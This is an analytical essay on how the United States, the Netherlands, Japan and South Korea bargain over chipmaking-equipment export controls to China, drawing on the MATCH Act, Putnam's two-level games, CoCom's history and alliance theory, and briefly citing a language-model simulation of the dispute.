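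ASML could replace some of these sales. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. It had already planned to raise its capacity for immersion machines by about 30 percent in 2027. An immersion machine that ASML cannot ship to Shanghai may therefore go to a factory in Taiwan or Texas. According to Parameter, JP Morgan's analyst expected in April that sales elsewhere would grow, but not enough to make up for China. While the shortage lasts, a ban costs ASML less than the value of its lost Chinese sales. It would cost more in a slump, when Chinese orders might be the only ones available.

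### The other toolmakers and the Korean chipmakers

American toolmakers depend on China about as much as ASML does. The figures in the table come from the companies' annual reports for financial years that ended in 2025, except ASML's, which is Bank of America's estimate. KLA makes machines that inspect wafers for defects.

| Company | Country | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | a little over 40% |
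| Lam Research | United States | 34% |
| KLA | United States | 33% |
| Applied Materials | United States | 30% |
| ASML | Netherlands | about 29% |

The three American companies together sold China roughly $19 billion of equipment and services, somewhat more than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. But that is equivalent to about 0.06 percent of America's national income, while ASML's Chinese sales alone are equivalent to about 0.8 percent of the Netherlands'. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026), Chris McGuire, a supporter of the bill, says chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese one and the third-largest American one.

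The burden of the chip controls reverses the NATO pattern, in which the largest member carried the heaviest burden for its size. Each NATO government chose how much to spend, whereas the burden of an embargo depends on where the toolmakers are. One of the most important, ASML, is in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

South Korea's exposure is different because Samsung and SK Hynix own large factories in China. Samsung makes about two-fifths of its NAND storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM memory in Wuxi. Both need to keep importing machines and parts. Washington exempted them from the October 2022 rules, first for a year and then indefinitely. At the end of 2025, it replaced the indefinite exemption with annual approvals of their supplies. Baumgartner's office describes the MATCH Act as banning immersion machines for "any destination inside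 a country of concern", which, read literally, includes Korean-owned factories.

### Has Washington compensated anyone?

Washington appears never to have publicly offered the Netherlands or Japan money for their toolmakers' lost Chinese sales. The exemptions for Samsung and SK Hynix were valuable, but they spared the two companies a loss that Washington's own rules would have caused.

American subsidies for new chip factories come closer to a side payment. In late 2024 the Commerce Department awarded up to $6.6 billion to TSMC, about $4.7 billion to Samsung and up to $458 million to SK Hynix, and companies that took the money had to limit their expansion in China for ten years. But Washington was mainly paying for factories and packaging plants in the United States, and the money went to chipmakers rather than to suppliers like ASML and Tokyo Electron, which Washington wants to withhold machines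 from China.

Japan has supported its chip industry mostly with its own taxpayers' money. Teece and Linden, in *US Allies, Partners, and Friends*, list a package of ¥774 billion from November 2021, almost a year before the American controls, including up to ¥476 billion for a factory that TSMC was building with Sony. They argue that allied controls will not last if they are "just an ongoing cost" to companies that do business with China, and that the partners should open their markets to each other to offset the loss. Washington's 2025 tariffs on Japan and the European Union instead made it harder for them to sell in the American market. Even before those tariffs, in a survey of a hundred Japanese companies that Teece and Linden cite, 59.5 percent reported higher costs from American trade measures and 33.8 percent from Chinese ones.

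The allies could instead share the losses the way they share the bill for depots and pipelines in Olson and Zeckhauser's example, with each paying an agreed percentage of whatever profit the embargo costs any of them. At ASML's current margins, JP Morgan's estimate implies a gross profit of perhaps €2.5 billion a year, well under a tenth of one percent of American federal spending. The sum is affordable, but ASML would have an incentive to exaggerate its lost orders. Congress would also have to vote money for a foreign company with record sales, when a threat might get the same result for nothing.

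### Who is free-riding?

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in the same press release that America has borne the costs while foreign suppliers "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". Backfilling means taking the orders that American companies have to refuse. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the bill, complains that the current rules put American companies last.

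Backfilling is a real risk in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials, but the revenue figures do not show it happening on a large scale. When Chinese factories were buying most heavily, China's share of revenue reached about 44 percent at Tokyo Electron in the year to March 2024 and about 42 percent at Lam in the year to June 2024. These totals cover every kind of machine, so they could still hide a shift of orders. ASML can hardly be accused of backfilling, because no American company makes lithography machines for chip production and there are no American orders to take.

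The bill's sponsors see ASML's €9 billion a year in Chinese sales as evidence of how much the Dutch controls still allow, while the Dutch government sees it as evidence of how much there is still to lose. Whether the Netherlands is free-riding depends on what it gains from denial. In the example above, the two followers receive a quarter of the benefit and bear three-fifths of the cost, so it would be unfair to call them free riders if they stayed out. But if each secretly valued the embargo at 20, it would gain by joining without any payment, and could hold out to get the leading state to pay for something it already wanted.

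No outsider can observe how much an ally values denial, and a government that hopes for a payment has reason to understate it. Nieuws.nl reports that the Netherlands shares the security concerns about sensitive chip technology but calls the MATCH Act unacceptable in its current form. The Dutch restricted ASML in 2019, 2023 and 2024 without any publicly known payment, which suggests that they put some value on denial, though American pressure preceded each step. The MATCH Act would take away about half of ASML's remaining business in China, and a government could sincerely have wanted the earlier restrictions and still find that this one costs more than it is worth.

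## Governments between Washington and their own chip firms

A Dutch trade minister answers to coalition partners, a parliament and a very large company, and terms that suit Washington are no use to him if he can't get them accepted at home. The comparisons of gain and loss so far leave this out, because they treat each ally as a single actor that puts one value on the embargo. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes such bargaining as a two-level game, in which a government negotiates with foreigners at one table and with its own parties, ministries and interest groups at another, and needs a result acceptable at both.

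### When foreign pressure helps one side at home

Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, and both countries wanted it to import less oil. At Bonn, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of national income, Japan pledged to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of the deal.

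In each country a powerful minority already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but could not get it past domestic opponents. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant, though his closest advisers knew he favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed". In Japan, the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. One finance official attributed the outcome 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed fifty-fifty. Putnam concludes that neither foreign pressure nor internal politics would have been enough alone, though he admits this is hard to prove.

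### What a government can get accepted

A government's win-set is the set of international agreements that it could get accepted at home on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Acceptance can mean a formal vote or the cooperation of a ministry, a union or a large company. Two governments can strike a deal only where their win-sets overlap. A leader who promises something outside his win-set will break the promise even if he meant to keep it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

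The size of a win-set depends on domestic interests, institutions and the negotiators' tactics. The less people would lose without a deal, the more offers they can reject, and the smaller the win-set. Disagreement at home can make a deal easier. Suppose 45 percent of voters would accept only a ban on new machines, 45 percent only a ban on servicing, and 10 percent either. Each ban then has 55 percent support against no deal, so a negotiator could win approval for either one. If 90 percent would accept only the ban on new machines, the servicing ban would fail.

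Institutions set how much support a deal needs. Fewer versions of a treaty can pass the US Senate when it requires a two-thirds vote than when it requires a simple majority. Negotiators can also widen a win-set with side payments, as Carter did when he offered wavering senators public works for their votes on the Panama Canal treaty. Such payments work only if they reach people who might change their minds.

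A small win-set is also a bargaining advantage. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. A dictator can't plausibly claim a constraint like that, so a leader who faces little domestic opposition may have a weaker position in international negotiations. Putnam takes this point from Thomas Schelling, who also warned that a negotiator who can't make concessions may end up with no agreement.

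### Moving the limits

In this invented example, restrictions on chipmaking tools for China are scored from 0, meaning none, to 100, meaning a complete ban on selling or servicing them. The Dutch cabinet can get up to 50 accepted at home, and Washington needs at least 40. They could agree on any level from 40 to 50, and might settle on 45. If Congress then refuses anything below 48, the American negotiator has less freedom but gets a better result, because the Dutch would still rather agree to 48 than have no deal. If Congress insists on 70, no deal is possible.

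Suppose that each point above 50 costs the cabinet's wavering supporters the equivalent of €50 million a year. Washington can offer them a yearly side payment $s$ or threaten a yearly penalty $T$, which they think it will impose with probability $q$. With both sums in millions of euros, the highest level the cabinet can accept becomes

$$N = 50 + \frac{s + q\,T}{50}$$

| Situation | Washington's minimum | Dutch maximum | Possible deals |
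|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| Congress raises the minimum | 70 | 50 | None |
| Washington also pays €500 million | 70 | 60 | None |
| It pays and threatens €1 billion, with a 50% chance of acting | 70 | 70 | 70 only |
| It pays without a threat, and the Dutch win a concession in Congress | 60 | 60 | 60 only |
| It threatens without paying, and the threat causes a backlash | 70 | 40 | None |

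The Dutch could win that concession with an offer, such as closer checks on where machines end up, or with a believable threat against American exporters. The last row accounts for the anger a threat can cause. Putnam thinks pressure from an ally backfires less often than pressure from an adversary, but he offers no way to predict the effect in a given case.

The example also assumes that Dutch rules stay as they are if the talks fail. Under the MATCH Act, Washington would then restrict Dutch machines itself. If the Dutch cabinet expects a level of 70 either way, it may prefer to run the licensing from The Hague. The bill would therefore raise Washington's minimum and, as long as the Dutch expect enforcement, the Dutch maximum too. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has given his parliament a reason to doubt that Washington would enforce it. Stan quotes him as saying that if Congress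 passes the act, the Dutch message to the administration "will be to not enforce it".

### The Netherlands

ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company, and Dutch governments make an effort to keep it satisfied. In March 2024, after ASML hinted it might expand abroad, the cabinet announced a €2.5 billion plan for housing, transport and technical education around Eindhoven, near the company's headquarters. In July 2024, Peter Wennink, who had retired as ASML's chief executive that April, said he had lobbied where he could to keep export restrictions from becoming too tight.

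ASML's current finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, as Stanciuc reports. ASML would lose those sales, so Dassen has reason to say this whether or not it is true. The evidence on whether controls speed up substitution is mixed, but the argument is useful in Washington because it presents ASML's interest as an American one. Dutch members of parliament have made a related argument, that the MATCH Act risks undermining the technological lead America wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

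Parliament has given the cabinet a good excuse to refuse. On 26 November nearly all the parties present backed a motion asking Congress not to pass the bill "in this form". Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) lists signatories from the socialist SP to the Christian conservative SGP, including D66, Sjoerdsma's party. Only the member from the far-right PVV did not sign. The following week, a parliamentary committee wrote directly to Congress, warning that the law would replace partnership with coercion. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) describes writing directly to Congress as unusual.

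In Putnam's terms, the motion makes the Dutch win-set look small, though the words "in this form" leave room for an amended bill. Washington has reason to doubt that the win-set is as small as it looks. Negotiators gain by understating what they could get accepted at home, and Dutch cabinets have tightened the controls several times since 2023 after complaining about American pressure. Sjoerdsma told the same debate that the government would do everything it could to stop the bill, so parliament was not holding back a cabinet that wanted to agree.

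The Dutch have also begun to lobby within American domestic politics. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, has announced a direct appeal to Congress. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma was to cut short a visit to Qatar for two days of talks with the administration and members of Congress. Such lobbying aims to widen the other side's win-set, and Putnam compares it to British diplomats courting Irish-American leaders.

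### Japan, South Korea and a German puzzle

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) both issues export licences and promotes the chip industry. Its predecessor used American pressure against its domestic rivals in 1978. METI introduced the 2023 controls by ordinance, without a vote in parliament, and its minister said they were not aimed at any particular country. That wording made the rules easier to defend at home without loosening them. METI also subsidises new chip factories in Japan, including those of the state-backed company Rapidus, which gives Tokyo Electron customers outside China. But METI's chip subsidies began before the American controls, so they are not clear evidence of a domestic side payment.

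Tokyo Electron depends more on China than ASML does, but Germann, Rolf and colleagues (2024) write in *A Chip War Made in Germany?* that both companies agreed to follow the American restrictions in law and in spirit. Japan has had no public quarrel like the Dutch one. A ministry that both regulates and supports an industry can settle disagreements with it in private, so the lack of a public quarrel is weak evidence of how hard Tokyo Electron has lobbied.

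The South Korean government bargained for the American exemptions that kept Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories supplied, and in October 2023 the president's office announced that they had become indefinite. South Korea had signed no formal agreement on matching controls by mid-2024, but Germann and colleagues describe its companies as practising "anticipatory compliance", cutting investments and partnerships in China before anyone ordered them to. A breakdown with Washington could cut off machines and parts for factories the two chipmakers have already paid for. Washington may therefore get some of what it wants without the Korean government having to win support for any measure at home. The companies may also have had commercial reasons to build elsewhere, including American subsidies.

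German firms have behaved differently from Japanese ones, although each country sends about a quarter of its chipmaking equipment exports to China. Germann and colleagues studied the chip design software supplier Siemens, the materials maker Merck and the toolmaker SÜSS MicroTec. All three German firms depend heavily on American technology, customers or facilities. Yet they put off complying until American officials ordered them to, or moved operations to reduce their legal risk. Another German firm, Raith, kept selling China a kind of electron-beam lithography machine that Japan had placed under export controls in 2023.

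Direct sales to China don't explain this well, because they make up only a modest share of revenue for at least two of the three companies. Germann and colleagues point instead to the German car industry, which buys chips from German firms and depends on the Chinese market, where Beijing could retaliate. If they are right, a toolmaker's sales to China don't reliably indicate its government's win-set, which also depends on other industries. But they infer the companies' motives from supply-chain links, and three companies are a small sample to generalise from.

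### Washington's own firms

American toolmakers want their foreign rivals bound by the same rules. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained to the Commerce Department that Japanese, Dutch and other competitors could still sell unlisted equipment to advanced Chinese factories and service it there. It asked Washington to get the allies to adopt matching controls. The toolmakers would gain more from having rivals meet the existing American rules than from stricter rules for everyone, which would also reduce their own sales in China.

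An early change to the MATCH Act fits that interest. The original bill would have banned exports to China of immersion DUV machines and of cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. In April 2026 the sponsors circulated a draft without the etch tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Lam Research, an American company, and Tokyo Electron dominate the market for those tools, whereas no American company makes immersion machines, which stayed in the bill. The sponsors had met significant opposition, but the article doesn't attribute it to Lam, and existing American rules already cover etch tools bound for advanced Chinese factories. The same draft softened the limits on servicing, which helped ASML.

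Chip designers ask Washington for permission to sell to China. In July 2023 the heads of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington to discuss China policy with officials, while their industry association publicly urged the government to hold off on further restrictions. Two years later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump days before the administration reversed its ban on the H20 chip. The timing suggests he helped persuade Trump, but Washington was also bargaining with Beijing over rare earths. When chip designers win permission to sell, they weaken the toolmakers' case for applying the controls to foreign firms.

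According to Stanciuc, support for the MATCH Act has grown in Washington since news reports linked Huang to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. A scandal around a chip designer may thus have raised the minimum that Washington demands from countries that make chipmaking machines.

Congress and the president also have different win-sets. The administration can now loosen its export rules without asking Congress. The MATCH Act would write some of those rules into law, so relaxing them would take another act of Congress. A president could not then trade them away at a summit with Xi Jinping, which should reassure an ally that fears an American reversal. But he would also find it harder to settle with The Hague at 60 if the law required 70. Putnam expected such constraints from the American separation of powers, which he thought made American negotiators stronger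 but their partners more wary of dealing with them.

### A simulation of the dispute

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play 13 actors arguing over the American controls of October 2022. The actors included the American and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI labs in both countries, TSMC, the EU and the allied toolmakers. Each received a profile based on public records and spent ten rounds trying to persuade the others. They rarely changed position, doing so in 1 of 370 opportunities with one model and 13 of 390 with another.

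The actors' positions depended more on their interests than on their nationality. The two American political actors wanted to expand the controls. Chipmakers and labs from both countries wanted looser thresholds, as did the toolmakers, TSMC, the EU and India. China's government preferred to keep the controls because they justified its drive for self-reliance, and Taiwan wanted to keep them because they preserved the importance of its factories.

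Nationality mattered more when the actors could make joint deals. None of the 77 deals they made paired an American actor with a Chinese one. After the researchers told every actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 did, so the result depends heavily on the instructions.

This is weak evidence about real governments. The profiles listed each actor's objectives and red lines, so a simulated toolmaker that argued for Chinese sales was partly repeating what the researchers had put in its profile. The models' training data ran to about 2024 and probably included accounts of how companies responded to the 2022 rules. The simulation also combined the toolmakers of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea into one actor, so it allows no comparison between the three followers. In a wider test, Le and colleagues asked models whether various policies would help or harm the actors they affected. Separate agents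 scored 0.65 out of 1, and 0.70 after three rounds of discussion, while a single model that read each whole case scored 0.77.

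## Informal and secret agreements between governments

Ministers can use an informal agreement to avoid a parliamentary vote they might lose. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with Washington to restrict their chip toolmakers, and neither asked its parliament to approve a text. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains why governments so often use informal agreements, which he defines as anything from an oral promise to a detailed document between executive branches. Such agreements are quick to make and need no ratification, the domestic approval that brings a treaty into force. Governments can also keep them quiet, revise them when conditions change, or drop them.

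The drawback of informal agreements is weaker commitment. A government that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it, while an informal promise is vaguer and fewer people may know about it. Informal promises can still settle important matters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, but he refused to put the promise in writing. The United States had removed them by the following April.

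Why would governments choose an agreement that is easier to break? The legal scholar Guzman answers that enforcement between states is wasteful. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, but when a state loses its reputation, nobody receives what it lost. Suppose a breach costs the two sides $L$ between them, and a formal treaty adds a loss of reputation $R$. If the chance of a breach is $p_i$ under an informal agreement and $p_f$ under a treaty, the treaty is better for them jointly only if

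$$(p_i - p_f)\,L > p_f\,R$$

Suppose a breach causes a loss of $L = 40$ under an informal agreement and $L + R = 100$ under a treaty, where $R = 60$. An informal agreement with a 30 percent chance of breach has an expected loss of 12. A treaty has an expected loss of 20 if it lowers that chance to 20 percent, and 10 if it lowers it to 10 percent. With these values, a treaty is worth having only if it prevents most of the breaches that would occur under an informal agreement.

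Later researchers have doubted that efficiency alone explains why states choose informal arrangements. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) describes the usual view that states choose informal organisations for benefits that formal ones lack, but puts more weight on what powerful states want. Koremenos (2014) cites the legal scholar Jacob Cogan's argument that informal arrangements let governments act on differences in power that they cannot admit formally. She adds that earlier claims about informality had hardly been tested.

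In Lisa Martin's theory, a threat to an ally is believable if backing down would embarrass the government that made it, and backing down from a private threat is less embarrassing. But the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki showed in a 2007 model that private threats can work as well as public ones, because the threatened government can give way without public humiliation.

### Unwritten, non-binding or undisclosed

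People call an agreement informal when it is unwritten, not legally binding, or secret, but an agreement can have one of these traits without the others. In 1933 an international court ruled that Norway was bound by an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given Denmark in 1919. The 1939 German–Soviet protocol dividing eastern Europe was secret, but both governments signed it and meant it to be binding.

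| Arrangement | Written? | Legally binding? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–Soviet protocol, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Lists, but probably no founding text | No | Its existence from 1953, its lists never |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1996 | Yes | No | Yes |
| US–Dutch–Japanese understanding, 2023 | Unknown | No known treaty | Its existence, but not its terms |

Whether an agreement is unwritten, non-binding or secret helps predict how it will fail. If nothing is in writing, the parties may later disagree about what they promised. If the agreement has no legal force, a new government can leave it easily. Secrecy protects ministers from voters and from the target country, but it also prevents parliaments and rival companies from noticing a breach.

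### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, began work in January 1950. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that CoCom's members had ever written down their founding agreement. Casey (2023) writes in *Export Controls—International Coordination* that Washington revealed the committee's existence in 1953, after members of Congress complained that allies were not helping. Researchers had to reconstruct CoCom's lists by comparing the member states' own lists.

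Casey notes that domestic politics might have kept many European governments from joining CoCom openly, and that secrecy let them deny taking part if Moscow threatened to retaliate. In 1979 German officials still thought CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because parliaments would then have to debate the embargo.

CoCom had no treaty, but it followed set procedures. It kept lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed every other member's consent, and officials met weekly in Paris to consider requests. Members made 1,087 requests in 1977, almost two-fifths of them from the United States. Officials approved 836 and refused 31, and the rest were pending or withdrawn. Although every member had a veto, the United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals, much as Cogan's argument would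 suggest.

A government could also override the committee by declaring a national interest. An American official counted about 12 such cases in 30 years. Members acted independently more often than that, since they also settled awkward cases privately or never submitted them to the committee.

### Why CoCom held together

Bown (2023) attributes the early consensus partly to the allies' dependence on American aid, but the size of the embargo list followed the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 much more closely. According to figures that the Office of Technology Assessment collected, aid to Western Europe fell from $6.3 billion to $2.9 billion a year between 1949 and 1951, while the list grew from 86 items to 270. In 1954 aid was again $2.9 billion, but by August the list was down to 170 items. Aid may still have mattered, since a 1951 law required Washington to end it for countries that shipped embargoed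 goods, but Washington never did so.

In *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno stresses that CoCom let each member government know what the others would withhold, so it could judge whether its own sacrifice was worthwhile. CoCom also depended on American leadership, and it worked best when the United States limited the list to goods with a clear military use and obeyed the rules itself.

The record broadly supports him. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its embargo was narrow. In the 1970s the United States became the largest source of requests for exceptions, and other members followed. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. One American sale of machines for grinding precision ball bearings probably helped the Soviet Union guide its missiles. According to the National Academies, Washington persuaded the other members to stop granting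 exceptions for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. But fear of Moscow had risen at the same time, so American leadership was not the only change.

The best-known breach of CoCom's controls came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet approaches. It changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*. CoCom was supposed to keep firms from suspecting that a competitor would take any order they refused.

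A treaty might not have helped, because Toshiba Machine lied to its own government about what it was exporting. CoCom received a tip in 1985, but it had no inspectors, and Japan's trade ministry accepted the company's denial. Japan and Norway revised their controls only after American officials pursued the case in 1987.

Lind and Mastanduno think a coalition against China faces worse conditions than CoCom did. The allies disagree more about the threat, and they trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet bloc, which never accounted for more than about 10 percent of their trade. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government after another, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

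Even so, they advise against the new CoCom proposed by the export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein. A formal body would force governments to choose openly between Washington and Beijing, and some, perhaps South Korea, would decline to join. This argument is strong against a public treaty but weaker against a quiet committee with regular meetings and a shared control list, which is what CoCom was.

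### The understanding of January 2023

The Diplomat (2023) reported that on 27 January 2023 a White House spokesman confirmed that Dutch and Japanese officials were in Washington for talks but declined to say whether there was a deal on chips. The US government acknowledged a deal within days. According to Casey, neither ally had explicitly acknowledged coordinating with the United States as of September 2023. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) wrote that the Dutch government's silence was worrying ASML's investors.

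CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* tried to work out the terms before either ally had issued its rules. Officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because some details were unsettled. CSIS thought all three governments were keeping quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Some Dutch changes might never become public, such as a switch from judging license applications case by case to refusing them by default.

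Sources confirmed to CSIS that the deal restricted advanced lithography machines and barred Dutch and Japanese companies from replacing the American tools that China could no longer buy. CSIS inferred which lithography machines it covered from what the two countries' companies made, what the American rules of October 2022 were meant to stop, and what Dutch law allowed. The Dutch already withheld EUV machines from China, and the oldest machines were no use for advanced chips. The new limit most likely fell at immersion DUV machines, since an American government commission had recommended restricting them in 2021.

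Any deal on immersion lithography machines had to go beyond the Wassenaar list, which did not include them. The list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, or whose smallest printable feature is 45 nanometres or less by the formula $k_1\lambda/NA$, with $k_1$ fixed at 0.35. An immersion machine uses light of exactly 193 nanometres. The formula does not account for repeated exposures, so it gives a smallest feature of 50 nanometres for these machines.

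CSIS expected the Dutch government to use an article of EU law on goods that might contribute to nuclear weapons or missiles, which would explain why Washington kept mentioning Chinese weapons laboratories. The Dutch used the article on public security instead. CSIS correctly predicted that they would restrict immersion machines without a new act of parliament, but its prediction was too simple, because the 2023 rules covered only the 2000i and later models. The Dutch added the older 1970i and 1980i a year later.

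### What the allies' rules left out

The three governments still control different things. The table compares the American rules of October 2022 with those the Netherlands and Japan adopted in 2023.

| What is controlled | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed advanced machines | Licence required | Licence required |
| Ordinary machines for an advanced Chinese factory | Licence required | Mostly free, unless officials suspect a link to weapons |
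| Sales to named Chinese chip firms | Licence required | No public list of such firms |
| Work by a country's own citizens in advanced Chinese factories | Licence required | No equivalent rule |

A Japanese company could therefore sell a Chinese factory an unlisted cleaning machine that its American competitor was not allowed to sell. The gap in servicing goes back to at least the 1970s, when Washington wanted CoCom to control manufacturing know-how as well as products, and other members objected that their laws gave them power only over equipment. After 2023 Washington asked ASML to stop maintaining machines in China. Lind and Mastanduno say that stopping would break ASML's contracts.

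Some governments may prefer such gaps. Wolf, a former head of American export administration whom Casey quotes, says some allies are glad when Washington applies US law to their companies, because they share its aim but lack the legal power or political will to act themselves. They can then tell Beijing that the decision was not theirs. Wolf says other allies resent the practice.

### Was the deal quick?

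On Lipson's account, an informal agreement should come quickly. Washington reached this one with Japan and the Netherlands 16 weeks after its October 2022 rules, while a change to the Wassenaar list can take three years. But American officials had consulted the allies before October, so the talks took longer than 16 weeks. Japan's controls took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, almost 11 months after the American rules.

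Chinese factories used the interval to stockpile machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to the company's quarterly results. ASML said it was filling older orders, mostly for machines that make less advanced chips, so stockpiling explains only part of the rise. Still, a CoCom decision that applied to everyone at once would have left buyers less time to stockpile.

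The speed may also owe more to existing law than to informality. Both governments could restrict exports by ministerial order, so they could have published a non-binding joint statement just as fast. Saying nothing gave them some protection from Beijing and from critics at home, but only until they published their rules.

### Backsliding and disputes

The lack of an institution should have made it easier for an ally to resume sales, as Drezner feared. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has publicly withdrawn its controls, but this is weaker evidence of compliance because the terms of the understanding are secret. The Dutch government let ASML ship some restricted machines until the end of 2023, then partly revoked the licence. Outsiders cannot tell whether it broke a promise by allowing those shipments or whether Washington had agreed to them.

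The prediction of more disputes fits the evidence better. Since 2023 the governments have argued about spare parts, servicing and the older immersion models, with no shared list and no deadline for answering each other. But CoCom's members also quarrelled constantly, often about American delays, so an institution would probably have changed the way the allies argued more than the number of arguments.

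Under CoCom's rules, the Dutch and Japanese governments would also have had a say over American sales. Washington would have needed their consent to sell China an embargoed chip, whereas it licensed Nvidia's H200 on its own authority. They might well have agreed, since CoCom refused none of the American requests for exceptions in 1977. But when Washington asked for more exceptions in the 1970s, its allies did too.

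## Fear of being dragged in, fear of being deserted

No treaty obliges Japan or the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines, but both expect the United States to defend them under existing treaties. A government that refuses Washington on chips may therefore worry about losing that protection. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, explains how fears of abandonment and entrapment affect what allies do for each other. Abandonment means that an ally leaves the alliance or withholds support. Entrapment means being dragged into an ally's conflict over interests one does not share, or shares only partly.

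Steps that reduce one risk increase the other. A state that supports its ally gives the ally less reason to leave, but the ally may then take a harder line against its opponent and draw the state into a conflict. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were alarming Germany. He did little to reassure it because he feared that France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried.

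### What tips the balance

The balance depends most on how much each ally needs the other. A state fears abandonment more if it cannot hold off its enemies alone and has no other protector. Shared interests reduce the fear of entrapment, because the ally's disputes are then also the state's own.

Snyder notes that a vague promise to defend an ally gives a state more bargaining power over that ally than a firm one, but deters the adversary less. Washington ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 and has since avoided a clear promise to fight for it, which should make Taipei anxious to please Washington. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its export blacklist in June 2025, which fits that expectation.

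A strong state also needs its weaker allies, though less directly. During the Cold War, Western Europe needed American forces, and the United States needed to keep Western Europe from falling under Soviet control. Neither could easily leave, and Snyder thought this was a major reason NATO's members kept quarrelling. ASML may give the Dutch some of the same security, because Washington has a strong interest in protecting the only maker of EUV machines.

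### Entrapment is more than an expense

The Netherlands would be entrapped if Beijing began to treat it as an opponent in a conflict that the Dutch had joined mainly to satisfy Washington. ASML's lost Chinese sales do not meet that definition. If the Dutch government also wants China to have fewer advanced chips, the Dutch are losing those sales for a goal they share with Washington.

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, reports that some Japanese policymakers and industry leaders feared in 2023 that the controls would provoke Beijing and hurt firms with many Chinese customers. The first fear is about entrapment and the second about cost.

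An ally that weighs all of this joins the controls if

$$(g_1 - g_0)\,V + B > (r_1 - r_0)\,H + L$$

Here $g_1$ is the chance that Washington would defend the ally if the ally joins the embargo, $g_0$ is the chance if it refuses, and $V$ is the value of that defence. $B$ is what the ally gains from denying China chips. The chances of a damaging conflict with China if the ally joins or refuses are $r_1$ and $r_0$, $H$ is the harm from such a conflict, and $L$ is the lost sales. The risks of abandonment and conflict affect the ally's decision only to the extent that joining changes them. An ally that greatly fears abandonment may still refuse if it thinks its chip policy will not affect Washington's decision to defend it.

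Most research on entrapment examines whether weak allies drag strong ones into war. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which a U.S. commitment emboldened an ally to act aggressively and the United States then fought for it. That finding does little to reassure a weak ally, which has less control over its partner. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik 2026) argues that weaker allies can fear being dragged into a war and being deserted at the same time. In the late 1950s, Japan worried that the American bases on its territory would pull it into a war with the Soviet Union or China.

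### Who should comply first?

The table ranks the three allies by their security position alone, without looking at what they did.

| Ally | Main threat | American troops | Other protectors | Own quarrel with China | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | China and North Korea | About 55,000 | None of similar strength | Yes, over disputed islands and the seas around Taiwan | 1 |
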